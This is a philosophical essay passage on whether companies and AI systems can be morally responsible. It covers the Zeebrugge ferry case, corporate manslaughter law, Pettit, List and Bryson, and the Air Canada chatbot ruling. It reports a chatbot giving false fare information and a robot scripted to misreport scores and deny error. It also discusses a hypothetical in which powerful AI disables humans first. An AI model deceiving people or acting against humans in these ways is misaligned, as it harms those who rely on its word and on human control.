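While Missouri's courts treated Celia, a human being, largely as property, the law treats a company much like a person. A company has no body, but it can own a ship, sign contracts and sue people who break them. Whether it can also be to blame becomes pressing when the way it works kills people and nobody inside it seems to have done anything bad enough to account for the deaths.

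### Zeebrugge

On the evening of 6 March 1987, a car ferry called the Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. The sea flooded in, and the ship capsized in about two minutes. The British government's record of the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193.

The assistant bosun, a junior crew member, was responsible for closing the doors. He told the official inquiry that he had been asleep in his cabin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* (1990). The captain, David Lewry, couldn't see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were closed because nobody had reported a problem. His lawyer later said Lewry had relied on procedures that had proved safe on 60,000 crossings.

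The inquiry severely criticised the company that ran the ferry, where no single person was responsible for safety. A crewman's oversleeping could sink the ship only because nobody checked whether he had done his job. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had dismissed the request. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), quotes a much-repeated judgement on the company: "From top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness."

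### The case against the company

An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing, and in 1989 prosecutors charged seven people, from the assistant bosun to directors, and the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter. The company's lawyers argued that only a human being could commit manslaughter. The judge, Sir Michael Turner, rejected that argument, but in October 1990, after 27 days of trial, he told the jury to acquit the company and five of the seven individuals. The prosecution had alleged an "obvious" risk that the ferry would sail with its doors open, but Turner said, "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them." After the acquittals, the prosecution dropped its case against the other two individuals.

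The company escaped conviction because of a rule called the identification doctrine. In 1957 the English judge Lord Denning had compared a company to a human body, with directors and managers as its brain and ordinary employees as its hands. A company could be guilty of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as part of its brain was personally guilty. Judges interpreted this narrowly, and in a case about Tesco the House of Lords decided that the manager of a single supermarket was not senior enough. At P&O there was not enough evidence to convict anyone that senior, and the court could not add together several people's smaller failings to establish a guilty mind.

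The doctrine favoured large companies, because the more widely a company spread its decisions, the harder it was to find one person whose guilt would count as the company's own. Nobody at the ferry company was in charge of safety, so there was no obvious candidate, and the disorganisation that the inquiry condemned helped to protect the company in court. By the mid-1990s, English prosecutors had brought only four manslaughter cases against companies and won one, against what was effectively a one-man business. The Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld the doctrine in 2000, according to LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference (No.2 of 1999)* (2000), a case note from a London solicitors' association.

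English law had long made employers pay for some of their employees' wrongs, even when the employer had done nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability. A manslaughter conviction, by contrast, would have meant that the company itself had done wrong.

Parliament made this easier to establish with the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, which came into force in April 2008. According to the Act's official notes, liability no longer depends on the guilt of one or more individuals. An organisation now commits an offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes someone's death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected of it. Senior management's part must be a substantial element of the failure. The jury may consider whether "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" encouraged the organisation to break safety law. The penalty is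 a fine, and the court can also order the organisation to fix what went wrong.

Prosecutors have used the new offence with mixed results. Lion Steel pleaded guilty after an employee, Steven Berry, fell about 13 metres through a skylight while repairing a factory roof, according to the judge's sentencing remarks in *Regina v Lion Steel Equipment Limited* (Gilbart, 2012). The first case against a National Health Service trust collapsed when the judge found that the trust had no case to answer (Dyer, 2016, *First case of corporate manslaughter against NHS trust collapses*).

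A conviction under the Act doesn't prove that a company is a moral agent, any more than the hanging at Falaise proved that a sow was one, because a legislator might support the Act only to make ferries safer through fines. But the ferry case counts against treating comparable power as a condition of moral agency. The bereaved families had far less money and legal help than P&O, and they needed the state to confront the company. This made P&O harder to call to account, but nobody would say it made P&O less responsible. Bryson's advice to keep companies small enough for a democracy to govern makes better sense as a point about enforcement than about moral agency.

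### Pettit's three conditions

The ferry was one of the examples in "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), in which the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued that companies can be responsible in their own right. He gave three conditions that make any agent fit to be held responsible for a choice:

1. The agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, or right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options in those terms.
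3. It has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgement.

The ferry company seems to meet all three. It had to choose whether to fit warning lights, it could base that choice on its captains' requests, and its managers could have ordered the lights. The crowd on Nadia's railway platform does not meet them, because it has no way of reaching a judgement as a crowd.

A sceptic may say that the company's judgement is just shorthand for what its managers thought. List answers that economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and that if a good explanation requires a property, this is provisional evidence that the property is real. That supports the claim that a company has goals, but much simpler things may have goals too. Pettit's argument about voting goes further by showing how a company can reach a judgement that its members don't share.

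Suppose a ferry company's three directors must decide whether to run a faster timetable. They agree that the timetable is acceptable only if the crews will still get enough rest and the procedure for closing the doors is reliable.

| | Will crews get enough rest? | Is the door procedure reliable? | Run the faster timetable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anita | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colin | Yes | No | No |
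| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Although each director is consistent, the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that everyone agrees would follow from them. If the board adopted the majority's answer to every question, it could not explain its decision to anyone who asked. Pettit called this the "discursive dilemma". One solution is for the board to vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. The board would then run the faster timetable, even though two of its three directors think it unsafe.

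If the directors must also judge a third premise, such as whether the engines can take the strain, and each doubts a different one, every premise passes by two votes to one. The board then adopts a timetable that *all three* directors think unsafe. The problem extends beyond this voting rule. List and Pettit proved that a group's views can depend entirely on its members' views and still not match them question by question. A group can't guarantee consistency by adopting the majority view on each issue.

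Suppose the new timetable leaves a crew exhausted and a ship sinks. Each director answered the questions honestly, and in the second version none of them wanted the timetable, but the company adopted it anyway. If a single person had adopted it on the same evidence, we might well blame that person. Pettit argued that in such cases, blaming only individuals can leave a shortfall in responsibility.

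The example shows more convincingly that a company can have a judgement of its own than that the company is guilty. If every vote was reasonable, perhaps the company was reasonable too, and just unlucky. If the fault was to keep a voting rule that could approve a plan the whole board feared, whoever chose or kept that rule shares the blame. The real ferry company's failure also looked quite different, since the problem was largely that nobody had taken charge of safety. Pettit's argument fits that case if many people each fell a little short and the company's system turned their small faults into a large one.

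### Objections to blaming companies

An obvious objection is that a company feels nothing, so P&O could not feel the remorse the bereaved might want from it. List replies that being fit to be held responsible requires the ability to make moral judgements and act on them, and that feelings are a separate matter. He thinks something must be conscious, or at least potentially conscious, to matter in its own right. On his view, a company could therefore be a moral agent without being a moral patient, the reverse of Tom's cat.

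Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued in 2017 that a company can also have something that plays the role of guilt. It can admit fault, treat the admission as a reason to compensate people, and change its rules to make a repeat less likely. Robert Harris did much less than this. But a company can also publish an apology because its lawyers expect one to reduce the damages, and if nothing in the company felt anything, it is hard to say what would distinguish guilt from a convincing imitation.

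Another objection is that companies act only through people, so the people must be responsible for what companies do. Pettit replied that when boiling water breaks a closed flask, one particular molecule strikes the weak spot, but the boiling made it nearly certain that some molecule would. In the same way, a ferry company can supervise its doors so poorly that someone will eventually leave them open. On the Herald that person was the assistant bosun, who overslept, and the company's arrangements made his mistake fatal.

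This doesn't excuse the people involved. List holds that individuals are responsible for a group's action to the extent that they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the system that produced it. Their combined responsibility may still be less than we would assign to one person who had done it all alone. British law also separates corporate from individual liability. Prosecutions for corporate manslaughter are of the organisation, but directors remain personally liable under other laws, according to the safety regulator HSE's guidance, *About corporate manslaughter*.

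Bryson objects that a fine deters a company only because the people who control it would suffer from the loss, and she makes a related point about shell companies when she argues against legal personality for AI. Her claim is plausible, but a fine might also change a company without hurting the people who make the change. A salaried safety manager might rewrite the door procedure after a fine because it is her job, even though she lost no money. Yet she presumably wants to do her job well, or at least to keep it. If nobody in the company cared about its money, its reputation or its passengers, a fine would not change what the company did.

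The objection is also a problem for Bryson's own argument. To close the responsibility gap, she assigns responsibility for an AI system to the organisation that develops and owns it. If that organisation can answer only through individuals, we then have to find those individuals, and at Zeebrugge that search ended with seven acquittals. So she has some reason to accept that companies can be responsible in their own right, even if only people can feel a penalty.

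### From companies to machines

List thinks that anyone who accepts that companies can be responsible should be open to the idea that AI systems can be too. He defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue them. Humans do this with brains, companies with meetings and departments, and AI systems with electronics. He suggests that a company is a kind of AI system built out of people.

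Like Matthias, List thinks that AI systems can create responsibility gaps, but he doesn't conclude that a system must be responsible simply because nobody else is. A hurricane can also do terrible damage that nobody is to blame for, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. To be responsible, a system would have to meet his version of Pettit's conditions, which are the ability to make moral judgements and respond to them, access to the relevant information, and control over its choices.

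He treats whether a given system meets them as an empirical question, and in 2021 he thought there was still a large gap. Engineers might narrow it by programming in moral rules or by training a system on many examples of good decisions. Rules are easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write down all of morality. Training may come closer to human judgement, but it makes the system's future behaviour harder to verify.

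List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on full responsibility for them. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they did nothing wrong. Anyone who doubts that machines can be moral agents could easily accept the liability proposals, because they secure compensation for victims whether or not anyone is to blame.

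Toni Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, draws a similar comparison in international relations, whose theorists often treat states as agents. She distinguishes flesh-and-blood moral agents from institutional ones, such as states, and from possible "synthetic" ones. Any moral agent must be able to deliberate, understand its actions and their likely results, evaluate its reasons and act accordingly. Organisations can qualify without being conscious or resembling a human being. Machines might one day qualify as synthetic agents, but she argues that the systems of 2024 lacked "reflexive autonomy", a judgement she says will need reassessing as the technology develops.

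Erskine is more worried than List about crediting machines with moral agency too soon. One of her examples is the Super aEgis II, an armed robotic sentry tested in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. If soldiers and governments come to think that such a weapon has duties, they may stop seeing restraint as their own responsibility. People can also shift blame onto a company, but a company, unlike the sentry, has people inside it who can object to a bad decision.

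### What a company has and a machine lacks

List acknowledges that people make up a company, whereas they usually only design an AI system and start it running. He thinks this makes the machine's agency, if anything, more separate from ours. A company's views depend entirely on its members' views, so it took a mathematical result to show that the two can still differ. An AI system's views don't depend on people's in this way. Its designers influence it as parents influence a child, who still makes her own decisions as an adult.

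That is a good reply to someone who says that the machine is merely its makers acting indirectly, but it does less to show that the machine can answer for itself. Pettit describes a well-run company as "conversable", meaning that people can challenge it with moral reasons and expect it to respond to them. If you write to a ferry company about its doors, the person who reads the letter may know what it would be like to drown, and the company may understand the complaint only because that person does. List accepts that a company's conversability might come from its members, but thinks this doesn't matter so long as the company as a whole responds to reasons, which a machine could do by other means.

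The voting example can't settle this disagreement. It shows that a company may reach a conclusion that no director holds, but directors who know what tiredness is supplied each "yes" and "no" in the table. The ability to judge may therefore still be entirely theirs, even though the content of the company's judgement is separate from them.

Suppose the ferry company gradually replaces all its staff, including the board, with software, and its letters to bereaved families remain as thoughtful as before. If List is right, the company remains responsible throughout, provided that the software weighs moral reasons. A defender of the peer view would say that the company became less responsible as people left, and that by the end there was no one for the families to hold responsible. List and the defender can agree that the ordinary company, with its staff still in place, is a proper target of blame.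 Corporate responsibility therefore gives only limited support to the responsibility of AI systems. It shows that a responsible agent need not be a single human being or have feelings of its own, but not that it can do without people, because every company that anyone has successfully called to account has had some.

A defender of the peer view can therefore treat a company as something peers do together, so that blaming it is still a way for people to hold each other responsible. This defence is reasonable, but it allows an organisation to be accountable without being a peer in any ordinary sense, as long as its members are peers. The claim that only peers can be accountable then needs an exception.

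The case puts only the ferry company's susceptibility in question, since its staff could understand complaints, it could make demands of others in court, and it had more than enough power. Penalties and criticism can influence a company that feels nothing, but as far as anyone knows they do so by influencing people who work for it or own it. The comparison with companies doesn't settle whether anything in an AI system could play the role of those people.

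## The proposal to make robots legal persons, and the case that AI cannot be a peer

A ferry company can answer for a disaster partly because it has people in it who understand complaints and care about being fined. A robot has no such people inside it, but in February 2017 the European Parliament raised the question of whether robots should have a legal status of their own.

### Electronic persons

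A legal person is anything that a legal system treats as having rights and duties of its own. Most human beings are legal persons, and so are companies. New Zealand has given the same status to the Whanganui River, mainly so that nobody can own it. Legal persons don't all have the same rights and duties. A company, for example, can sign a contract but can't marry. Lawmakers could therefore make a robot a legal person by passing a law, without assuming that it is a moral agent.

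The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution adopted by a large majority, asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm done by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial proposal was to treat the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members of the Parliament reasoned that robots become less like simple tools of a maker or owner as they grow more autonomous, so ordinary liability rules might not be enough.

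Suppose a delivery robot knocks Lena off her bicycle and breaks her wrist. Its maker says it learned its route after leaving the factory, and the shop that owns it says nobody there told it to use the cycle lane. If the robot were an electronic person, Lena could claim against the robot, which would presumably have money or insurance to cover such claims. She might get paid sooner, but if the robot had only €5,000 and her treatment cost €20,000, the shop might say it didn't owe her the rest.

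Parliament could only make a request, which the Commission was free to refuse as long as it justified its refusal, according to the law firm Dentons. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter urging the Commission to reject electronic personhood. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do and no existing legal model fitted. A robot with the status of a natural person would have human rights, such as a right to dignity. The company model relies on human beings to represent and direct the company, and a trust needs a human trustee.

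The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and Parliament abandoned the idea in an October 2020 resolution stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead puts duties on the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them.

The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. All three laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, so their supporters were probably at least as worried about giving rights to rivers as to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or marrying. California has dealt more directly with who is responsible for harm. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by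 arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Under that rule, the shop could not answer Lena by saying that the robot acted on its own.

None of these laws shows that a machine couldn't be a moral agent. Missouri law denied Celia much of a legal person's standing, but she was still a moral agent. Bryson's argument against electronic persons is meant to give a reason that doesn't depend on what legislators decide.

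### Law as dissuasion

Bryson first made the argument in a 2017 paper with two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, gave a short version, and she has added to it since. In outline:

1. Law keeps order mainly by dissuading people from doing wrong.
2. A penalty dissuades only those who have a lasting aversion to it.
3. The people who control an AI system can remove any such aversion, or build the system without one.
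4. So courts can't rely on penalties to dissuade an AI system.
5. So making the system answer for harm would mainly protect the people who control it.

The opening premise is why Bryson doesn't think it is enough for a robot to have its own money. She accepts that the robot could then compensate Lena, but it will go on using the cycle lane if that earns more than it pays out for the occasional broken wrist. Many lawyers would give compensation a larger role than Bryson does, but few would be happy with a system that paid for injuries and did nothing to prevent them.

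In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson (2020) argues that nobody can program the kind of aversion that law relies on. Anyone can write a program that outputs "Don't put me in jail!", but it would lack the aversion most human beings have to losing their status and years of a short life. That aversion affects everything they do. Other social animals have something like it; guppies, for example, can die of fright when separated from their school.

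She then imagines a robot fitted with a camera, a timer and a bomb that goes off if the robot sees nobody for ten minutes. The robot might behave exactly as it did without the bomb, because nothing connects the bomb to the way it chooses its actions. The threat of solitary confinement might therefore not deter it, even though the robot, unlike a human being, cannot safely spend ten minutes alone. Bryson adds that even a robot that could reason about the bomb would feel no fear, though depending on its goals it might begin to plan over shorter periods.

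That last concession matters because a robot that changes its plans has responded to the threat. Suppose Lena's robot tries to make as many deliveries as possible, and a court will take it off the road for a month if it enters a cycle lane. A competent planner would stay out of cycle lanes, whether or not it felt fear. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, largely accept this. They think debates about machine consciousness and pain are irrelevant, and that designers can easily make AI systems respond to incentives. They object that designers can just as easily remove that response.

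A civil servant wants a promotion, worries about her pension and remembers her last reprimand. If a minister tells her to do something illegal, she has reasons to refuse, and the minister can't remove them. The shop has much more control over its robot than the minister has over her. It could delete the robot's memory of the suspension, or change its goals so that lost deliveries no longer count. It could also run the same software in another robot, so that the court's suspension would apply only to the original hardware. Bryson wrote in 2021 that people can easily design artefacts "to ignore any penalty".

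Human aversions aren't fixed either. Severe depression can make someone indifferent to almost any threat, and a gang may make prison easier to accept by promising to look after a man's family. But nobody else can alter a person's aversions at will, as an owner might by editing a robot's files, so the third premise is really about control. Engineers might be able to give an independent custodian control of a robot's goals, so that the shop could not change them. This would be hard to do securely, and someone would have to watch the custodian, but the robot's being digital doesn't obviously rule it out. Developers can't always alter a trained system as precisely as they would like, but they can usually replace it, which serves an owner's purpose just as well.

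### Copies and owners

Schmitz and Bryson also argue that people can cooperate and enforce rules on one another because they are roughly equal in power and have similar motives. Digital systems, however, can grow or change almost instantly. If a city bans a dangerous human courier, it has one fewer courier, but a company whose robot loses its licence might have a thousand more running the same software by the next morning.

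Insofar as this is a point about power, it has the same problem that arose with the ferry company, because a powerful offender is harder to call to account but no less responsible. Copying creates another problem. If a thousand robots run the same program as the one that hit Lena, it isn't clear whether there is one offender or a thousand, or whether suspending one of them punishes the right one. This question rarely arises with human beings, because each has one body and one continuous memory. To hold a machine to account over time, a community would need a way to decide when it was dealing with the same machine.

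Ownership raises a different worry. CASSIS's *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023) presents a paper in which Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Bryson distinguish real peers from "faux" ones. They argue that a machine may choose how to achieve its ends, but at least one human always chooses the ends, and that person's interests may differ from those of the people who deal with the machine. Suppose Omar's employer gives him an AI "colleague" to plan his deliveries. It may sound as though it wants him to have an easy day, but his employer can change it overnight to give speed more weight, without telling him.

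A stronger version of this worry is that what someone owns or designs can't consent to the terms of a community, and so can't be a member of it. Ownership alone can't establish this, since Newsom owned Celia and she was able to refuse him. Design is a better reason. If the maker builds a robot to welcome whatever terms people offer, its agreement reflects only what the maker wanted. But parents also shape what their children want, and most children become able to reject their parents' terms. Consent depends on whether a being can refuse, and some designed things might be able to.

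### The ultimate shell company

Bryson's final argument is that people would exploit the new status. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, calls AI legal persons "the ultimate shell company". A shell company exists mainly on paper, and people sometimes set one up so that it will be liable instead of them when something goes wrong, though a court might still try to reach the owners of an ordinary shell company.

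The collapse of the International Tin Council in the 1980s shows what can happen when a court can't hold those behind a legal person liable. A group of states had borrowed heavily through the Council to control the price of tin. When the price fell, the Council could not pay its debts, and the English courts decided that its creditors had no claim against the states because their contracts were with the Council. If robots could shield companies from victims' claims in the same way, companies would have good reason to leave the riskiest work to robots.

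This is the most convincing part of the case against the Parliament's proposal, but it holds only if the law would release the owners from liability. A legislature could make Lena's robot a legal person and still hold the shop liable. She would then be no worse off than she is now, though it is hard to see how the robot's new status would help her.

### Who has something to lose

In the slides for her 2026 talk, Bryson sorts beings by whether they are unique and vulnerable, and by whether they can know and execute law.

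| | Unique and vulnerable | Replaceable or invulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Able to know the law and carry it out | Most people and many companies | Shell companies, and software that can apply the law |
| Unable to do one or both | Animals, people who lack the necessary understanding, and poorly designed AI, such as a system with no autosave | Nearly all artefacts, and everything else |

She seems to put peers, who have both rights and obligations, in the top left-hand box. People in a coma can be hurt but can't follow the law, so we owe them protection and expect nothing in return. A shell company has lawyers who know the law very well, but it has nothing to lose. Software that can apply every clause of a contract also has nothing to lose, as long as someone has kept a copy of the software.

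If an AI has no autosave, there is only one copy of what it has learned, and a power cut could destroy that copy. Bryson regards this as a fault that engineers should fix. In her view, we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to", and keeping backups is one way to avoid building such AI.

However, the table doesn't show that AI can't be a peer. Software that could apply the law and had no backup would belong in the top left-hand box with most humans, so an engineer could apparently create a peer just by not backing up the software. Bryson could reply that being easy to destroy isn't enough, since a unique vase is also easy to destroy but doesn't care about anything. That is surely right, but then what matters is whether a being *cares* about what it may lose, and the table doesn't include that.

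Whether someone is to blame also probably doesn't depend on their being unique. Suppose doctors could use a copy made the night before to restore someone who died. A murderer with such a copy would have much less to fear from execution, but he would be just as much to blame, at least if his victim had no copy. Likewise, no penalty could deter a fanatic who looks forward to dying, but most people would still hold him responsible for killing people.

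These examples show a limit of the whole argument from dissuasion. Like the view of the optimists Strawson criticised, it rests on the usefulness of blame and leaves out the demand for goodwill that resentment expresses. If a human courier had ridden into Lena because he couldn't be bothered to brake, she would resent him whether or not her resentment improved his riding. If penalties can't reliably influence a robot, that is a good reason not to punish it, but we need a further reason to think that resenting it would be misplaced.

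Schmitz and Bryson offer a standard for when it is proper to hold something responsible, which Bryson's original definition lacked. They assume that we hold things responsible in order to maintain or improve a society, and conclude that only adult human beings should count as moral agents. But the court that hanged Celia was maintaining its society, and it still wronged her. The standard therefore has to depend mainly on whether holding something responsible improves a society, and we can't judge that without independent moral standards.

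### Responsibility gaps and ethics sinks

If the robot can't answer for Lena's wrist, someone else may have to, but it isn't obvious that anyone can fairly be held responsible. Matthias described this problem as the responsibility gap. He thought it unfair to blame the makers of learning machines for conduct they could neither predict nor control.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. If its programmers warned that it might choose unexpected targets, it seems unfair to blame them when it does. It also seems unfair to blame its commander, who didn't choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Blaming the aircraft would make sense only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thought we could not, because it can't suffer. He concluded that using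 such weapons would be wrong, since someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

Armies could respond to more autonomous weapons by expecting more of the people in charge. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* places legal duties on persons and never on weapons, and suggests that a commander's duty to take precautions may be greater when a weapon has more sophisticated autonomous functions. The manual thus treats growing autonomy as a reason for the user to be more careful, whereas the European Parliament had treated it as a reason to doubt whether the owner should be answerable.

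Schmitz and Bryson are more worried about gaps that people fail to notice. They use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap hidden by the mistake of treating something unsuitable as a moral agent. Suppose Lena claims sickness benefit while her wrist heals, and the office's software flags her claim as fraudulent. The clerk tells her that "the system" decided. The software's designers have never heard of her, and the minister says that individual cases are a matter for the office. Because everyone thinks of the software as having made the decision, nobody notices that there is no one to answer for it.

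They argue that ethics sinks result from decisions about how to design the software and the office that uses it, so AI doesn't make them inevitable. They recommend keeping clear lines of human responsibility, making sure that staff can check the software's work, and keeping AI out wherever it makes an office less legitimate or less able to look after the public in the long run. Checking the work doesn't require understanding everything inside the software. If a program marks the points on which two documents disagree, a clerk can read the documents to see whether it marked the right ones. Bryson makes the same point about companies, whose auditors look for records of what employees did without examining their synapses.

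The clerk also needs the time and authority to overrule the software. If she has forty seconds for each file and gets into trouble for overruling it, her signature only makes her a convenient person to blame. Madeleine Elish, a researcher whom Schmitz and Bryson cite, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An office can therefore misplace responsibility even when it assigns it to a human rather than a machine.

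Good records provide what Bryson calls accountability, the capacity to trace responsibility. In 2018 she wrote that after every death involving a driverless car, the world had known within a week what the car perceived and why it acted as it did. Such records often show that someone was careless, and Bryson suggests that the law could treat a failure to keep them as negligence in itself. But records may also show that everyone was careful and that the machine did something nobody could have foreseen. The owner could still have to pay, under the kind of strict liability List proposed, though perhaps nobody would be to blame. That would be a real responsibility gap, but it may be no worse than when lightning kills someone and nobody is to blame.

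### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline didn't give such refunds after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, he took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which deals with small claims.

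In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a "remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to compensate Moffatt.

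Rivers may have credited the airline with a bolder argument than it meant to make. The airline's claim about agents and representatives would also cover a human being at the check-in desk, so it doesn't necessarily imply that machines can be responsible for what they do. But the case shows how an ethics sink might work. The chatbot had no money to pay Moffatt and nothing to lose, so if the tribunal had accepted that the chatbot answered for itself, he would have had nobody to claim from.

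It also suggests that Schmitz and Bryson's precise definition is too narrow. They describe an ethics sink as hiding a responsibility gap, but there was no gap in this case. The airline had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could have checked its answers. Treating the chatbot as responsible would have created a gap. The same could happen with Lena's robot if the shop had known for months that the robot was using the cycle lane.

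### Other ways to give AI a status

Floridi and Sanders, who count artificial agents as accountable but not responsible, could accept everything Bryson says about dissuasion and still call Lena's robot a moral agent. Schmitz and Bryson reply that the measures Floridi and Sanders propose, such as deleting a bad machine or cutting it off from the network, merely remove a hazard and aren't meant to bother the machine. Calling these measures accountability, they argue, is like calling a fly a moral agent because people swat it. The two sides would do much the same things to the robot. The risk in Floridi and Sanders's vocabulary is that the shop could delete the robot's software, say it had held the robot accountable, and never explain why it had ignored the complaints.

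Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, argues that a being's moral status depends on how people perceive and relate to it, and can't be determined from its inner properties alone. Schmitz and Bryson warn that companies could exploit this by designing products to attract sympathy, and that a society might then grant moral status to whatever had the largest advertising budget. This is a serious objection, but it applies most directly to moral patients, since people might come to care about a household robot without thinking that it owed them anything. A theory of moral *agency* based only on how people relate to something would have the same trouble with the sow of Falaise as the descriptive reading of Bryson's premise.

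In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies grant to solve practical problems. A society could grant these separately, giving an AI system only the ones needed to solve a particular problem. This might help when no owner can be found. Suppose a trading program keeps running after its creator dies, paying for its computing with its earnings. If a court could treat the program as a defendant, it could seize the program's funds to compensate the people the program had cheated. Shipping law has long let courts do something similar by arresting a ship to secure a claim when its owner is out of reach.

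Bryson and her co-authors also held that legal personality is a useful fiction whose parts can be separated, so they and Leibo's group disagree more about whether giving any of it to AI would help than about what it is. It probably wouldn't help Lena, because she can sue the shop. It might help the victims of the trading program, though the law could also make it an offence to release a program that nobody can trace or stop. Neither solution would make the program a moral agent, just as a court can arrest a ship without treating it as one.

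Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), imagine much more powerful AI systems with goals of their own that conflict with ours. Humans and AI systems could then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, even though both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Both sides could then gain from trade, but only for as long as neither destroyed the other.

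Suppose, for example, that an attack would bring either side a single gain worth 10, while trade would bring each side 2 a year. If both expect to trade for more than five years, and value later gains as much as earlier ones, neither has a reason to attack. Without enforceable contracts, there might be no trade, and attacking would then look better.

This bears on Bryson's second premise. If a system owns property that it needs for its goals, a fine could influence it without making it suffer. But the proposal works only if the system's goals are its own and fairly stable. If an owner can rewrite them, the fine matters to the owner rather than the system. Bryson would also ask why anyone should build machines that we have to bargain with for our safety, and Salib and Goldstein would have to answer that somebody may build them anyway.

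### Cannot and should not

Bryson has put her conclusion in stronger and weaker forms. In 2018 she wrote in one piece that there is "no way" to make AI itself accountable, and in another that there is no way to do it "today". With Schmitz, she writes that digital systems can "never" rationally be treated as legal or moral agents. But in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016), she accepts that it may be technically possible to build AI that meets present requirements for moral agency. She argues that doing so would be deliberate and avoidable, and that avoiding it would be the most ethical choice, though she admits this is open to debate.

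The 2016 version fits her premises best, because most of them concern how people now build and use AI. Lena's robot has no lasting aversion to losing anything because nobody gave it one. The shop can change its goals because its makers allowed this, and can restore it because someone made a backup. People's ability to copy and edit software comes closest to being inherent in digital systems, but engineers could make both harder. Every artefact has a designer by definition, but that doesn't mean the designer controls it for ever.

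These premises give good reason to think that present AI systems aren't peers in any sense that requires a reliable response to penalties, but they don't show that no AI system could be. For the rest of her conclusion, Bryson needs the claim that people *should not* build such a system. She argues that companies and politicians could blame the machine for their own decisions, and that human beings would have to compete with it. She adds that a machine that feared injury and longed for status could have a bad life, which we can prevent by not building it that way.

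Some researchers have suggested that very capable AI might need motives of this kind. Bryson sees no evidence for that, and says that if it turned out to be true, it would be time to stop and decide how much agency to allow. That advice is sensible before the machine is built, but less helpful afterwards. Parents who should never have had a child still owe the child a good deal, and when she grows up she will be responsible for what she does. In the same way, even if nobody should make an artificial peer, that doesn't settle what we and it would owe each other if somebody did.

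The proposal for electronic persons shows that legal status is separate from susceptibility to penalties. A parliament can vote to let a robot sue and be sued, but it can't make the robot care about losing a case. The proposal also adds to the susceptibility condition. It is not enough that a penalty could influence a being now if someone who profits from the being's conduct can switch that influence off later.

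## Robovie and the experiments on blaming machines

Bryson thinks people shouldn't hold machines responsible, but many already do. *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports an early experiment in which researchers had a robot deny students a $20 prize they had won. Each of the 40 undergraduates spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a talking humanoid robot on wheels built by a Japanese laboratory.

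Kahn's team later published the script in *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013). Robovie offered to shake hands, showed the student some bonsai trees and said it was worried about how quickly some were dying. It contradicted an experimenter about where the trees came from, and the experimenter admitted Robovie was right. It complimented the student's shoes and said it would wear the same ones if it had feet. Then the student had two minutes to find at least seven of the 20 items on a card. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to succeed, but Robovie kept score and always announced that the student had found only five.

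If a student objected, Robovie replied, "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that," and pointed out that the student had seemed nervous. If a student asked for the experimenter, it said there was no need, because "I am the one responsible." A second experimenter intervened if the student became angry or the argument became repetitive. Some students accused Robovie of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

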